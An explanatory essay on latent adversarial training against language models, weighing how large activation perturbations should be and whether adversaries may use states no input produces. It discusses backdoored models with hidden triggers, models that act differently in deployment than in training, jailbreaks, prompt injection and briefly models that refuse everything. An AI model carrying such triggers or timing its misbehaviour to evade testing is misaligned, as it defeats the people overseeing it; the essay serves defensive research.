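# Off-manifold activations and how strong a latent adversary should be

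## How a latent adversary works and why its strength must be limited

Latent adversarial training (LAT) trains neural networks, mostly language models, to behave well in situations that their developers did not foresee. While the model processes a text, a search procedure alters its activations, the numbers it computes internally, until the model misbehaves. A training step then adjusts the model so that it behaves well despite the alteration. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) used LAT to make chat models harder to jailbreak (talk out of their safety training with a clever prompt). They also used it to remove unwanted knowledge and backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger.

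A latent adversary searches for changes to a model's internal activations that make the model fail. Researchers disagree about how large to let these changes be. With a tight limit, the adversary may miss failures that a real input could trigger. A loose limit lets it push the model into internal states that no input produces and force any output, so a model that fails under those conditions may still be safe in use.

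### Inside a language model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, a step called embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately.

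A layer adds its output to a running vector instead of replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and every layer reads from it and writes to it. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, write the update as

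$$h_t^{l} = h_t^{l-1} + a_t^{l} + m_t^{l}$$

where $h_t^l$ is the vector at token position $t$ after layer $l$, and $a$ and $m$ are the contributions of the attention and feed-forward parts. These vectors $h$ are the activations, or latent states, that a latent adversary alters. In the two Llama models that Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, studied, each one is 2,048 or 4,096 numbers long. A model with 32 layers computes 3,200 of them for a prompt of 100 tokens.

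After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the final vector with an output vector for each token in its vocabulary. Each result is a raw score called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

The residual stream is a sum, so anything added to it stays there unless a later layer cancels it. If someone adds a vector after layer 8, every layer from 9 onwards reads the altered sum.

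### Adversarial training, and why text makes it hard

The idea of training against an adversary comes from image classification, where tiny changes to the pixels can make a good classifier give the wrong label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the remedy as one problem nested inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

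Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the model's weights, and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The change to the image is $\delta$, and $S$ is the set of changes the adversary may make. The inner problem is an attack on the current model, and the outer problem is ordinary training on the attacked images.

If training brings the worst-case loss close to zero, no change within $S$ can fool the model on those examples. The guarantee stops at the edge of $S$, so choosing $S$ amounts to deciding which attacks count. For images there is a sensible way to choose: Mądry and colleagues let each pixel move by a small amount, on the reasoning that the altered picture should look the same to a person. (Even so, their best network on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, got only 46% of the attacked images right.)

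The inner problem is much harder for text than for images. An attacker can adjust a pixel's brightness slightly, but tokens are discrete, so the attacker cannot improve a prompt by small steps and has to try combinations of tokens instead. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible 20-token strings to append to a prompt.

*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) showed how easily a text search can miss adversarial prompts that exist. The experimenters first used brute force to find prompts that made a model emit a rare string, then ran the text-search methods of the day over the same space. Those methods failed. Since brute force had already found working prompts, the failure was due to weak methods and was no evidence that the model was robust.

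Search has improved since. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), also from 2023, uses gradients to pick promising token swaps and finds suffixes, often nonsensical ones, that break many models. But Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) point out in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* that a single GCG attack needs hundreds of thousands of model evaluations, and training needs new attacks throughout. They let the adversary alter the embedding vectors instead of the tokens, which makes it an embedding-space adversary. One attack by R2D2, an earlier training method built on GCG, took about 128 times as much computation as one of theirs, and a whole R2D2 training run took 299 times as much as theirs. In *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (October 2026), Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski still gave the computation needed for discrete attacks (attacks made of real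 text) inside a training loop as a reason for using continuous ones.

### The LAT objective and one round of the attack

LAT moves the attack further into the network. Split the model at some layer into two parts: $f$, which turns a text $x$ into activations, and $g$, which turns activations into an output. The adversary adds $\delta$ in between. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, give the objective as

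$$\min_{\theta}\; \sum_i \;\max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

For each training example, the adversary finds the $\delta_i$ of length at most $\varepsilon$ that makes the output worst. Training then looks for weights that minimize the sum of these worst-case losses. Here $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, and length usually means the L2 norm, or ordinary straight-line length. An embedding-space adversary is the special case in which $f$ is only the embedding lookup. He et al. add the loss on the unaltered example, so that the model also trains on its ordinary task.

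The perturbation $\delta$ stands in for inputs that the developers failed to think of. Users are not expected to add it to the activations themselves, and Casper and colleagues state that resistance to latent tampering is not their goal. The hypothesis is that failures that are hard to trigger by searching through text will be easier to trigger by perturbing the activations, where the model represents concepts more compactly and abstractly.

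The standard way to find $\delta$ is projected gradient descent (PGD). The procedure starts with $\delta$ at or near zero, adds it to the activations, runs the rest of the model forward and computes the loss. It then runs backwards through the same layers to get the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to $\delta$ raises the loss fastest, and takes a step of size $\alpha$ that way:

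$$\delta' = \delta + \alpha\,\frac{\nabla_\delta L}{\|\nabla_\delta L\|}$$

(Implementations differ in how they scale the step; Xhonneux and colleagues use only the sign of each component of the gradient.) Last comes the projection, which pulls $\delta'$ back if it has left the budget:

$$\delta \leftarrow \delta' \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{\varepsilon}{\|\delta'\|}\right)$$

Suppose the budget is 6 and the step has left $\delta'$ with a length of 7.5. Multiplying by 6/7.5 = 0.8 keeps its direction and brings its length down to 6. The next round starts from this new $\delta$. After several rounds, the procedure freezes $\delta$ and adjusts the weights to give the good answer with the altered activations in place. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses 16 rounds and a budget of 6.0 in its LAT set-up. He and colleagues estimate that eight rounds of the attack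 take about two-thirds of all the computation in LAT.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst $\delta$. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of a few images and got nearly the same loss every time, which they took as evidence that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. They tested small image classifiers, and the result may not hold for attacks on a language model's hidden activations.

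The budget is also harder to interpret than it was for images, because a person can see whether a change to a picture is slight but can't judge this from 4,096 activation values. Casper and colleagues report that they could not easily interpret the perturbation size or choose it in a principled way. They also tried a measure of size that corrects for how widely each neuron's values range, and found no clear difference in results.

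### Untargeted and targeted attacks

The objective above describes an untargeted attack. The adversary raises the loss on the good answer $y$, and any $\delta$ that does so will serve, whether the model then gives a harmful answer, a wrong one or gibberish. A targeted attack uses a second text, a chosen bad answer $\tilde{y}$, and the adversary makes that answer as likely as it can:

$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\, \tilde{y}\big)$$

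If a user asks for help with a burglary, $y$ is a refusal and $\tilde{y}$ is a set of instructions. The targeted adversary is closer to a person attacking the model because it makes the instructions likely, whereas the untargeted adversary makes the refusal unlikely.

Sheshadri and colleagues used triples of a prompt, a harmful completion and a harmless one. Their adversary altered activations only at the prompt's token positions, because the adversary and the model optimise for different answers. This style of training has a "toward" term, which makes the safe answer more likely under attack, and an "away" term, which makes the harmful one less likely. It also needs a way to preserve the model's utility (how well it does its ordinary work, including answering harmless requests). Xhonneux and colleagues report that R2D2's developers found a utility term necessary, since without one a model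 can start refusing everything.

In the jailbreak experiments of Sheshadri and colleagues, untargeted LAT did about as well as targeted LAT against some attacks and much worse against others. Untargeted LAT still has the advantage of requiring no example of the failure, and Casper and colleagues used it for that reason, to address failures that nobody had listed. With a large enough perturbation, though, an untargeted adversary can wreck the output altogether, and a targeted one can make the model produce $\tilde{y}$ word for word.

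### Why an unrestricted adversary always wins

*Latent Adversarial Training* (Jermyn, 2022), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, described this difficulty two years before those experiments. It calls the model in training the Agent and the adversary the Surgeon. A Surgeon's advantage is clearest with an Agent that misbehaves only when its input contains the solution to a hard cryptographic problem. Searching over text is infeasible because finding the input means solving the problem. But there is presumably something like a switch in the middle of the Agent, and the Surgeon can flip it directly.

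The Surgeon's freedom to change activations also causes a problem. If the goal is a language model that never outputs the word "kill", the Surgeon can shift the final layer's activations strongly towards that word and make the Agent fail every time. Jermyn writes that "a sufficiently free Surgeon should always win," even against a very safe Agent.

Let $h$ be the final vector, and let $u_s$ and $u_f$ be the output vectors of a safe token and the forbidden one. Suppose the safe token leads by 8 in logit, so that $(u_s - u_f)\cdot h = 8$, and that $u_s - u_f$ has length 2. Adding $\delta$ to $h$ changes the lead by $(u_s - u_f)\cdot\delta$. The most efficient $\delta$ points directly opposite $u_s - u_f$ and reduces the lead by 2 per unit of length. A $\delta$ of length 8/2 = 4 in that direction makes the two logits equal, and a longer one puts the forbidden token ahead.

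Nothing in this arithmetic depends on what the earlier layers did. They may have correctly identified the request as dangerous, or they may have computed nothing of use, and in both cases the push is 4. (Real models rescale the final vector just before this step. That changes the number and leaves the argument as it was.)

Training against such an adversary does not teach the model much either. To keep the safe token ranked first under a budget $\varepsilon$, the model only has to widen that token's lead to more than $2\varepsilon$, which it can do without getting any better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

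Jermyn proposes barring the Surgeon from the last few layers and limiting how many activations it may change and by how much. Barring it from those layers removes this trick but leaves open how much freedom is too much elsewhere. In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) attacked activations just after the embedding step and found that changing those of a single token could control exactly what up to about 100 of the following tokens would be. In a model with 70 million parameters, controlling one output token took either replacing about 8 input tokens or changing about 1/24 of one token's activations.

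Attacks on activations are stronger than attacks on tokens mostly because they have a larger space to search. Choosing one token out of 50,000 gives an attacker about 16 bits, while an activation of 512 numbers at 16 bits each gives 8,192. After Fort adjusted for this difference, the two attacks were within a factor of two of each other in strength. The models Fort tested had at most 2.8 billion parameters, which was small even for 2023, so the exact figures may not hold for current models, but activations offer a larger search space than tokens in any model of this design.

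A limit that is too tight causes the opposite problem, because the adversary can miss real misbehavior. A commenter on Jermyn's post imagined an Agent that misbehaves when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number from a public factoring challenge. The Agent tracks this with one activation, which is tiny in normal use and huge when the factors appear. If the Surgeon may change each activation only slightly, it cannot make this one huge directly. It would have to find many small changes to earlier activations that together do so, and the commenter suspected that this could be as hard as factoring the number.

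### Typical states, reachable states and all vectors

How large a latent adversary's perturbations should be depends on which internal states it should use. Three sets of vectors matter here, each contained in the next.

The smallest set contains typical activations, like those that ordinary text produces. Luo and colleagues modeled this set by training a generative model on one billion residual-stream activations, collected while a language model processed web pages. They describe its samples as nearly indistinguishable from real activations. They also note that when a model is steered by adding a vector to its activations, larger additions push the activations out of this set and the text becomes less fluent.

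The next group is the reachable states, which are the activations that some input produces, however strange the input. A nonsensical GCG suffix produces reachable states because a user could type it, even though hardly any ordinary text resembles it. The number of prompts is finite in practice, while the space of vectors is continuous. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) starts from this mismatch. Strictly speaking, the reachable states are therefore isolated points, so a useful definition of "reachable" has to allow some tolerance around them.

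The largest set is simply all vectors of the right length, and most of them correspond to no input whatsoever.

"Off-manifold" is usually used loosely for any activation outside the typical region. This causes confusion because an off-manifold activation may still be reachable, meaning that some prompt produces it, and a user could then cause any failure that occurs there. The adversary's budget limits it to a ball around the current activation, which matches neither the typical region nor the set of reachable activations. Even a small ball contains vectors that no prompt produces, and a reachable activation that leads the model to give a harmful answer may lie well outside the ball.

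If the budget is too small, the adversary cannot move the activations of a harmless text to the states in which the model actually fails, so training does not fix those failures. A budget that is too large lets the adversary force bad output from states that never occur. The model is then trained to handle those states, which may weaken its ordinary abilities.

Researchers have taken three views on how much to constrain a latent adversary. Some would let it use activations that no input produces, so that it can expose failures whose triggers nobody can construct. Others would add a constraint beyond the budget $\varepsilon$ to keep it to activations the model could really have. A third group would choose $\varepsilon$ by experiment, training at several values, measuring robustness and utility at each, and keeping the value with the best trade-off.

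## The case for letting the adversary use states no input produces

The first view starts from the fact that a network's layers are not surjective, meaning that some vectors in a layer's activation space are not produced by any input. Casper and colleagues make this point in a footnote and count it as an advantage. An adversary that has to write real text can only find failures that a search through text would find, and developers already run such searches. If it can change the activations directly, it may set off a failure whose trigger nobody has thought of. Casper and colleagues call this a relaxation of the search over inputs, which means that LAT makes the search easier by dropping the constraint that every activation must come from a real input.

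The perturbation is only a proxy for unknown inputs, so their threat model (the dangers a defence is meant for) covers differences between development and deployment that nobody can specify beforehand, such as backdoors, jailbreaks, new kinds of attack, and events too rare to turn up in testing. The fair test of the proxy is whether the trained model does better on real inputs it never trained on.

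### The cryptographic switch

Jermyn's Agent with the cryptographic trigger shows why one might want such a proxy. Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, credits the idea to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and illustrates it with the factors of RSA-2048. Suppose a model multiplies any large numbers it finds in its input and compares the product with RSA-2048. If they match, an activation in the middle of the network changes, and the later layers respond by producing bad behavior.

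Even an adversary that understands this model perfectly cannot write down the input that would reveal the problem. But someone may publish the factors one day, and the model would then misbehave in use.

A latent adversary that acts after the comparison finds the switch by PGD. Because the later layers depend on the switch, the gradient of the loss has a component along it, and each step pushes it further on. Training then adjusts the weights until the model behaves well with the switch on, which weakens the connection between the switch and the bad behaviour.

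The state that exposes the failure is very likely one that no text produces. For example, if the prompt was a question about the weather, the residual stream now encodes both that question and the information that the factors of RSA-2048 have just appeared, a combination no input produces. If the adversary were limited to reachable states, it would again have to search for a prompt that really contains the factors, and LAT would lose its advantage in the case it was designed for.

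Hubinger extends the example to any condition that is easier to check than to produce. The date is a more ordinary case. If a model's training data includes a lot of web text, the date is a good clue to whether the model is still in training, and a developer can't reproduce next year's web pages in advance. For some conditions, nobody even knows whether a triggering input exists.

All this assumes that there is a switch and that gradient steps can find it. A model might instead spread or scramble the computation so that no modest change to its activations triggers the behaviour. Jermyn thought this unlikely for models that are not actively trying to deceive their trainers. But deceptive models cause the most worry, and he concluded that LAT would have to start before a model became deceptive.

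Casper and colleagues ran a practical version of the test. They planted eight backdoors in each model, then trained it further on data without triggers. They compared LAT with ordinary adversarial training and with random changes to the activations. On an image classifier, LAT improved the trade-off between accuracy and robustness by 68% more than pixel-level adversarial training, both for backdoors triggered by a small patch and for 18 kinds of attack left out of training. For backdoors triggered by natural features of the image, the advantage was only 1.5%.

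The results for language are weaker. On a text classifier, LAT's advantage was about 1%. On Llama-2-7B-chat, with the same backdoors in both runs, LAT removed them better than the alternative on one dataset and worse on the other, and some settings of every method entrenched them. The alternative in these language experiments was an embedding-space adversary, which already uses vectors that no token has. The comparison is therefore some evidence about which layer to attack, but very little about whether unreachable states are worth using at all. The image result is evidence on that question, though an image classifier is very different from a chat model.

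### The containment argument

Christiano's more general proposal, as Hubinger reports it, is to let the adversary describe a situation when it cannot construct one. Such a description, for example "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", is called a pseudo-input. Christiano sets two conditions. It must be easy enough for the model to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input, and it must be easy for the adversary to find a pseudo-input on which the model behaves unacceptably, if one exists. A perturbed activation can play the same role as a pseudo-input. The first condition then sets an upper limit on the adversary's freedom, and the second sets a lower limit.

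The lower limit has an exact form. As before, let $f$ turn an input into activations and $g$ turn activations into an output. Let $R$ be the set of reachable states, $R = \{f(x) : x \text{ is a possible input}\}$, and let $A$ be the set of states the adversary may use. Then

$$\text{if } R \subseteq A \text{ and } g(h) \text{ is acceptable for every } h \in A,\ \text{ then } g(f(x)) \text{ is acceptable for every input } x.$$

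Any input $x$ gives a state $f(x)$ in $R$. That state is also in $A$, and the model behaves acceptably everywhere in $A$, so it behaves acceptably on $x$. This conclusion still follows if $A$ also contains states that no input produces, though they make the demand on the model stricter than necessary. This argument underlies the suggestion by Casper and colleagues that LAT might support stronger assurances of robustness in high-stakes uses.

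In practice, training never quite establishes the second premise, because it shows only that PGD stopped finding bad states in $A$, not that $A$ has none. But the problem with the first premise is much more serious, because the set LAT uses does not contain the reachable states.

### Why a ball is both too small and too large

With a budget $\varepsilon$, the adversary's set $A$ consists of a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around the state of each training prompt. The state of a new prompt lies in $A$ only if it is within $\varepsilon$ of a training prompt's state. Suppose the budget is 6 and the nearest training prompt's state is 40 away, a distance invented for illustration. The containment argument then does not apply to the new prompt. The balls also contain many states that no prompt produces, since Mishra and colleagues prove that a steered activation almost surely matches no prompt.

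The set around a prompt also contains no states of longer prompts, however large $\varepsilon$ is. The state that $g$ reads is an array with one vector for each token position, so perturbing a 20-token prompt gives another array of 20 vectors, while a 40-token prompt has 40. This matters because many jailbreaks work by adding text to a request.

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, report that adversarially trained models may refuse a request attached to an optimised attack string, then comply when the user puts the same request in the past tense or translates it into another language. They separate two sources of error. Training can fail to find the worst perturbation near a training prompt, though existing methods are fairly good at finding it, or the training prompts can cover too little of what people actually write.

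One could try to fix coverage by enlarging the balls. Leaving length aside, the radius needed is

$$\varepsilon_{\text{cover}} = \max_{x'} \min_i \|f(x') - f(x_i)\|,$$

the distance from the worst-covered possible prompt $x'$ to its nearest training prompt $x_i$. But Jermyn's unrestricted Surgeon sets a ceiling. Call it $\varepsilon_{\text{force}}$, the smallest budget at which the adversary can force bad output from every model that still does its ordinary work. Containment is useful only if $\varepsilon_{\text{cover}}$ is smaller than $\varepsilon_{\text{force}}$, and nothing guarantees that. A ball that grows to take in a distant prompt grows equally in every other direction, including straight towards the forbidden output. I.e. the shape of the set is a problem as well as its size.

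More varied training prompts lower $\varepsilon_{\text{cover}}$ without changing the ceiling. Hu and colleagues generated such prompts with a diffusion language model, which can start from a harmful response and produce prompts likely to elicit it. They sampled 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour, kept the 16 most effective, and ran an embedding-space adversary on those. They also set $\varepsilon$ to infinity, mainly to avoid tuning it, so only the number of gradient steps limited the attack. The resulting models were considerably more robust than ones trained on fixed datasets. They took their settings from a baseline without the generated prompts, so the improvement seems to come from better coverage rather than a stronger adversary.

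In at least one setting, a larger ball provably improves a robustness guarantee. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, study a simplified, linear transformer that reads a series of example points generated by a hidden linear rule and predicts the value at a new point. During training, an adversary shifts each example's embedding by up to $\varepsilon$. At test time, an attacker alters the last few examples before the embedding step. Fu and Wang prove an upper bound on the error under this attack, and the bound falls as $\varepsilon$ rises.

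A ball should do well here because the inputs are continuous and the embedding step multiplies them by a matrix, which can stretch a change by at most a fixed factor $\sigma$ (its largest singular value). A ball of radius $\sigma r$ in embedding space therefore contains the effect of every input change of length up to $r$. Text has no such factor, because rewriting a request in the past tense is not a small step in any continuous input space. I'd put limited weight on the theorem for that reason, and because a falling upper bound does not mean that the error falls at every step.

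### The safety margin, and training for situations that never occur

Someone who accepts that balls fail the containment test can still defend a generous budget as a safety margin. A budget that is too small leaves real failures in place, whereas one that is too large does little harm as long as the model can resist the stronger attacks and still learn its task.

How hard it is to train a model to withstand impossible states depends on what it has to do in them. Hubinger follows Christiano in asking only for "acceptable" behaviour, a standard chosen so that always meeting it would not make a hard problem much harder. Honest mistakes and doing nothing useful are both acceptable, so a model pushed into a state that makes no sense can refuse or produce gibberish and still pass, provided it does not give instructions for a burglary.

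The untargeted LAT objective goes further, training the model to give the good answer in every permitted state, including states in which the perturbation has wiped out whatever the model had computed about the question. The "away" term of targeted training, which only makes a particular harmful answer less likely, fits the safety-margin argument much better. Casper and colleagues suggest similar training as future work, in which a language model would learn never to output a set of harmful strings, even against a latent adversary with few restrictions.

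The obvious objection is that the model trains on situations that never arise. Hubinger's formulation avoids this by weighting each pseudo-input by how likely the situation is to come up in deployment, so an impossible situation gets almost no weight. A norm ball has no such weights, so the adversary picks the worst state in the ball, which may also be the least likely, and training concentrates there.

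Some of those states may also look like failures for innocent reasons. A model that can write dialogue for a murderer presumably has some internal representation of murderous intent. An adversary that can activate it during a conversation about gardening will get alarming output, and training against that output could weaken the model's ability to write the murderer, though how much LAT reduces such abilities in practice needs to be tested. The unreachable state in the RSA-2048 case was informative because a real input containing the factors would activate the same mechanism. The gardening state has no corresponding real input. The adversary can't distinguish the two cases because the loss looks the same in both.

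*SecPO* (2026) found no benefit from the extra freedom when training models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads while working for someone else. It added ten embedding vectors to each training example, initialized as the embeddings of common words such as "the" and "of". An adversary then adjusted the vectors for five or ten steps to make the model follow the hidden instructions. Because these vectors are additions to the prompt, the attack avoids the length problem. *SecPO* tested three placements, and none gave a better trade-off between security and utility than training on fixed text attacks. It returned to text attacks, noting that real attackers supply text and not arbitrary embeddings. This is evidence against one low-compute form of relaxation at the embedding layer, with ten vectors and very few steps, but it does not tell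 us much about adversaries that work deeper in the network.

Casper and colleagues also restricted their own adversary. After each attack, they clipped the altered activations to the range between the smallest and largest values in the unaltered batch, to reduce the risk of pushing the model into an irrelevant part of the latent space. Clipping excludes extreme values but still allows any combination of values within that range, whether or not some text could produce it.

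## The case for keeping the adversary to plausible states

Christiano's first condition for pseudo-inputs is that a model can behave acceptably on all of them. This is also an argument for restricting the adversary, because whether any model can meet the condition depends on which descriptions count as pseudo-inputs. Hubinger reports in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* that Christiano would accept "an input that contains X" but reject a description of inputs that make the model want to kill everyone. The rejected description already specifies the failure, so an overseer would have to judge that any model, however good, misbehaves on those inputs. "An input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" doesn't specify how the model behaves, so a model could still behave acceptably on it.

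Jermyn's push on the final layer is the activation version of the rejected description. It raises the forbidden word's score directly, which sets the output regardless of what the rest of the network computes. A change halfway through the network that makes the model represent the factors as present is closer to "an input that contains X", because the later layers still have to respond to it. A plausibility constraint keeps the adversary's states close to ones the model could really have. Ideally, it would allow the mid-network change and block the push at the output. A limit on length can't do this alone, since the push at the output may well be shorter.

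### Weighting situations by their probability

A rule that sorts descriptions into allowed and forbidden is hard to write once the adversary may describe almost anything. Hubinger's alternative, the weighting by probability in deployment, has this form:

$$P(C(M,x)\mid x\sim \text{deploy}) \;\approx\; \max_{\alpha \in X_{\text{pseudo}}} P(\alpha(x)\mid x\sim\text{deploy})\cdot P(C(M,x)\mid \alpha(x),\, x\sim\text{deploy})$$

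Here $M$ is the model, $x$ is a deployment input, and $C(M,x)$ means that $M$ behaves unacceptably on $x$. A pseudo-input $\alpha$ is a condition that each input either meets or fails, and $X_{\text{pseudo}}$ is the set of conditions the adversary may choose from. The left side is the overall chance of unacceptable behaviour. On the right, $P(\alpha(x))$ is the share of deployment inputs that meet the condition, and $P(C \mid \alpha)$ is how often the model misbehaves on those inputs. The adversary looks for the condition with the largest product of these two probabilities.

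If one deployment input in a million contains the factors of RSA-2048 and the model misbehaves on all of these, the product of the two probabilities is one in a million. The model misbehaves, by definition, on every input that fits the description Christiano would reject, "inputs that make the model misbehave". But the share of deployment inputs that fit it is the model's real failure rate, which is tiny for a good model. The description therefore no longer makes a good model look bad, which is why Hubinger thinks a good enough estimate of the probabilities can replace most of the careful rule-writing.

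The right side can never exceed the left, because the inputs that meet the condition and cause misbehaviour are a subset of all the inputs that cause misbehaviour. It can be much smaller, though. For example, if a model has 100 separate triggers, each present in one input in 10,000, and no input contains two, the model fails on 1% of inputs. If each pseudo-input describes a single trigger, the largest product is only 0.01%. Allowing the description "an input with any of these triggers" raises the largest product to 1%, which equals the left side.

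Hubinger's post states that the approximation is exact if and only if some pseudo-input picks out precisely the inputs on which the model misbehaves. A reader pointed out that the "only if" half is wrong. If the set contains a single condition that every input meets, its probability is 1, the other factor is the overall failure rate, and the approximation is exact even though the condition also covers all the harmless inputs. The right requirement, the reader suggested, is that the condition with the largest product covers every failure. (An always-true condition gives the adversary no help in finding failures, of course, so exactness is not the only thing to want from the set.)

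Hubinger would get both probabilities from an amplified version of the model, meaning a more capable overseer built from the model, with humans involved at least at first. This overseer must judge how likely a situation is in deployment without being able to produce an example of it. Hubinger concedes that this looks hard, and that it may also be risky, because a model that knows how deployment differs from training is better able to choose when to misbehave.

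Carried over to activations, the same idea gives an attack with a price on improbable states. Write $h$ for the unaltered activations, $p$ for the density of activations in deployment, and $\tilde{y}$ for the bad answer, as before. If $L$ is the negative log-probability of $\tilde{y}$, taking logarithms of the product gives

$$\max_{\delta}\; \log p(h+\delta) \;-\; L\big(g_\theta(h+\delta),\, \tilde{y}\big)$$

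The adversary's objective rewards making the bad answer likely and penalizes moving into states that rarely occur. Nobody knows $p$, the distribution of states in deployment, and most of the constraints that researchers have proposed or tried are rough substitutes for it.

### Limits on which activations may change, and by how much

Jermyn's rules do not require any estimate of probability. *Latent Adversarial Training* justifies barring the adversary from the last few layers by arguing that interpretability tools could probably reveal anything suspicious in such a small part of the model. This argument only works if the number of barred layers does not grow with the model.

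LAT experiments have followed the rule loosely. In their jailbreak experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues attacked layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 of a 32-layer Llama-2 chat model. They chose several roughly evenly spaced layers because this typically worked better than attacking one. Each layer had its own limit on the size of the change. Changes to the residual stream accumulate, so four changes of length $\varepsilon$ in the same direction can add up to $4\varepsilon$. The separate limits therefore constrain the final state less tightly than they constrain each change.

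In their image classifier, Casper and colleagues attacked even closer to the output, after the last residual block, where only an averaging step and the final classification layer remain. LAT had its 68% advantage on this classifier, so an attack this close to the output can evidently teach a model something useful, at least in image classification. In their language models, they tried several layers and chose early ones, layer 3 of 24 in the text classifier and layer 4 of 32 in Llama-2.

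Jermyn would also stop the adversary from changing more than about 10% of the activations in a layer, since changing all of them could replace the model's state completely. In the earlier example, each unit of push reduced the safe word's lead of 8 by 2, so a push of length 4 erased the lead. If the direction of that push spreads evenly over all the activations and the adversary may change only a tenth of them, each unit reduces the lead by $2/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.63$, and erasing it takes a push of about 12.6. The adversary therefore needs a push roughly three times as long, and preventing the attack also requires a cap on the push's size. The same factor of $\sqrt{10}$ applies to any real concept that the model spreads evenly over its activations, so the rule favours meaningful changes only if the model keeps its concepts in a few neurons.

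The RSA-2048 objection described earlier is that an adversary with a cap on each activation may not be able to flip a large switch. The commenter who raised it suggested a total budget instead, which the adversary can use for a few large changes or many small ones. An L1 budget limits the sum of the absolute changes, and an L2 budget limits the straight-line length of the overall change. In a layer of 4,096 activations, a budget of 6 under either measure lets the adversary move a single activation by 6, which is still too little to flip a switch that needs a change of 100. If the adversary moves all 4,096 equally, it can move each by about 0.09 under L2 and 0.0015 under L1. An L1 budget therefore pushes the adversary towards changing few neurons, much as the 10% rule does.

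In reply, Jermyn said that the cap should depend on the model's weights, because a network cannot produce activations of arbitrary size. With inputs and weights of around 1 and $N$ neurons in each layer, a layer multiplies the activations by at most $N$, so the cap after $d$ layers is $N^d$. For 4,096 neurons and 32 layers this is about $10^{115}$, which is too large to exclude anything in practice. Jermyn's tighter version multiplies the largest eigenvalues of each layer's weights, each of which is roughly the most that its layer can stretch a vector. Even a stretch of 2 per layer allows activations to grow by a factor of four billion over 32 layers. His other suggestion, to penalize the adversary for the size of its edits instead of imposing a hard cap, seems more promising. It has the same form as the attack that penalizes improbable states, with edit size in place of improbability.

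### Clipping and per-neuron scaling

Casper and colleagues clipped activations to the batch's range in every attack, so their results don't isolate the effect of clipping. Its effect on a hidden switch depends on whether all the neurons share one range. If they do, a normally quiet neuron can reach the most extreme values of any neuron in the batch, and the adversary can probably flip the switch. If each neuron has its own range, a switch that stays off throughout the batch has a range close to zero, so clipping turns it off again whenever the adversary turns it on. Larger batches also widen the range because they contain more extreme values.

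An ordinary norm suits pixels because they all have similar ranges, but one neuron may vary a hundred times as much as another. Casper and colleagues corrected their measure of size for this, but it made no clear difference. One possible reason is that they ran every method at several values of $\varepsilon$, so each distance could be tested at a budget that suited it. Another is that scaling each neuron separately ignores how neurons vary together. Suppose two neurons each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.98, so they nearly always rise and fall together. Moving them in opposite directions by equal amounts, for a total length of 1, is a change of one standard deviation if each neuron is scaled separately. But the standard deviation along that direction is only 0.14, so the move is actually a change of seven standard deviations.

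*Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) describes an attack that normalises the perturbation so that its statistics match those of the model's own activations. This is meant to avoid generation collapse, in which a model pushed too far outputs gibberish. The attack succeeded in 4,862 collected cases across eight models, so an adversary restricted in this way can still find many failures. The paper also introduces a defence, a kind of adversarial training aimed at particular layers, and reports much better robustness to latent perturbations with no loss on general tasks. But Casper and colleagues would say that robustness to latent perturbations is not the goal. Matching the statistics is also a weak form of plausibility, because a vector can have the right average and spread and still correspond to no text.

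### Whitening

Whitening deals with neurons that vary together. It measures a perturbation in units of how much the activations normally vary in each direction, including directions that mix many neurons. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how every pair of them varies together. The adversary chooses a vector $z$ with $\|z\| \le \varepsilon$ and adds

$$\delta = \Sigma^{1/2} z$$

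to the activations. The permitted set is now an ellipsoid, long in directions where activations vary a lot and short where they hardly vary.

Suppose two activations are uncorrelated, a loud one with a standard deviation of 10 and a quiet one with a standard deviation of 0.1. An ordinary budget of 1 lets the adversary move either of them by 1. That is 0.1 standard deviations for the loud activation, which is barely noticeable, and 10 standard deviations for the quiet one, which ordinary text would essentially never produce. A whitened budget of 1 lets the adversary move either activation by one standard deviation, which is 10 for the loud one and 0.1 for the quiet one. The two sets of allowed perturbations have the same area ($\pi \times 1 \times 1$ and $\pi \times 10 \times 0.1$), so in this example whitening changes only the shape of the set.

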